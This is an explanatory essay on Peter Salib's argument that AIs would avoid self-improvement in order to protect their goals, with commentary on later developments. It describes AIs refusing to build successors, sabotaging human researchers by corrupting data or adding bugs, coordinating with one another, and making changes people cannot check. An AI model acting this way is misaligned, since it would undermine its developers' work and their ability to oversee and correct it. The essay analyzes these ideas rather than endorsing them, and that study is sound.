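It is often assumed that a capable AI would want to improve itself, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. The law professor Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues the opposite. A more capable AI with different goals threatens its predecessor just as it threatens people. An AI that cannot make sure its successor shares its goals therefore has good reason not to build one. (Salib uses words such as "want" and "fear" as shorthand for how an AI would act.)

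An AI that copies its goal into its successor can still create a rival. Salib imagines an AI that its builders rewarded for each paper clip it made. If it gives its successor the same reward, the successor benefits only from the paper clips it makes itself, so the two compete for metal.

An AI and its successor may value different things even if both are trained on the same reward, because the goal an AI learns may differ from the one its builders rewarded. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a setting where keys were scarcer than chests. When they later put it in a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. An AI rewarded for making paper clips might similarly learn to value bending metal. Its successor might discover that casting is faster and learn to value that instead.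 The successor would make more paper clips, but the first AI would consider it a failure because it didn't value bending metal.

To avoid this, the first AI would have to find its real goals among billions of weights and transfer them intact. It would face the same problem as people who want to verify an AI.

Salib argues that whether AIs will improve themselves depends on the order in which they acquire three abilities: recognizing the danger of self-improvement, improving themselves, and aligning their successors. An AI that can improve itself before it recognizes the danger will do so, at least for a while. Salib thinks AIs will most likely recognize the danger first and learn alignment last, because most people can understand the danger, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. If alignment turned out to be easier than improving AI, that would be good news, because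 people would probably solve it soon too.

Salib therefore predicted that AI progress would level off at about human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". AIs might resist competitive pressure better than people do, since they could show one another their code or reason that an exact copy would make the same choice. They might also slow human researchers by corrupting data or adding bugs. Such sabotage would delay more powerful AI, but it would offer little reassurance to people who want AIs they can check.

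Events since 2024 give the prediction little support. AIs now do much of the work of building their successors, and METR judged that progress at Anthropic had sped up. This does not refute Salib's reasoning, because these AIs work under human direction and may not pursue lasting goals of their own. But it suggests a weakness in the argument, which is that companies train AIs to be useful for research and replace those that aren't, so an AI that refused to help would probably not stay in use for long.

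Salib notes that companies are likely to stop running old models once they have better ones, which also changes an AI's incentives. An AI that expects to be replaced can't protect its goals by refusing to build a successor, because people or another AI will build one anyway. It may do better to take part and influence the result. Some improvements carry little of the risk Salib describes. A new tool or a faster computer doesn't change the weights. And an AI whose goal is only that a task gets done may not care which system does it.

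An AI that behaved as Salib expects would avoid changes that it could not verify itself, but it might still make changes that people could not check. If it found a way to read its own goals and pass them on, it would have no further reason to hold back, even if people could not follow the method.
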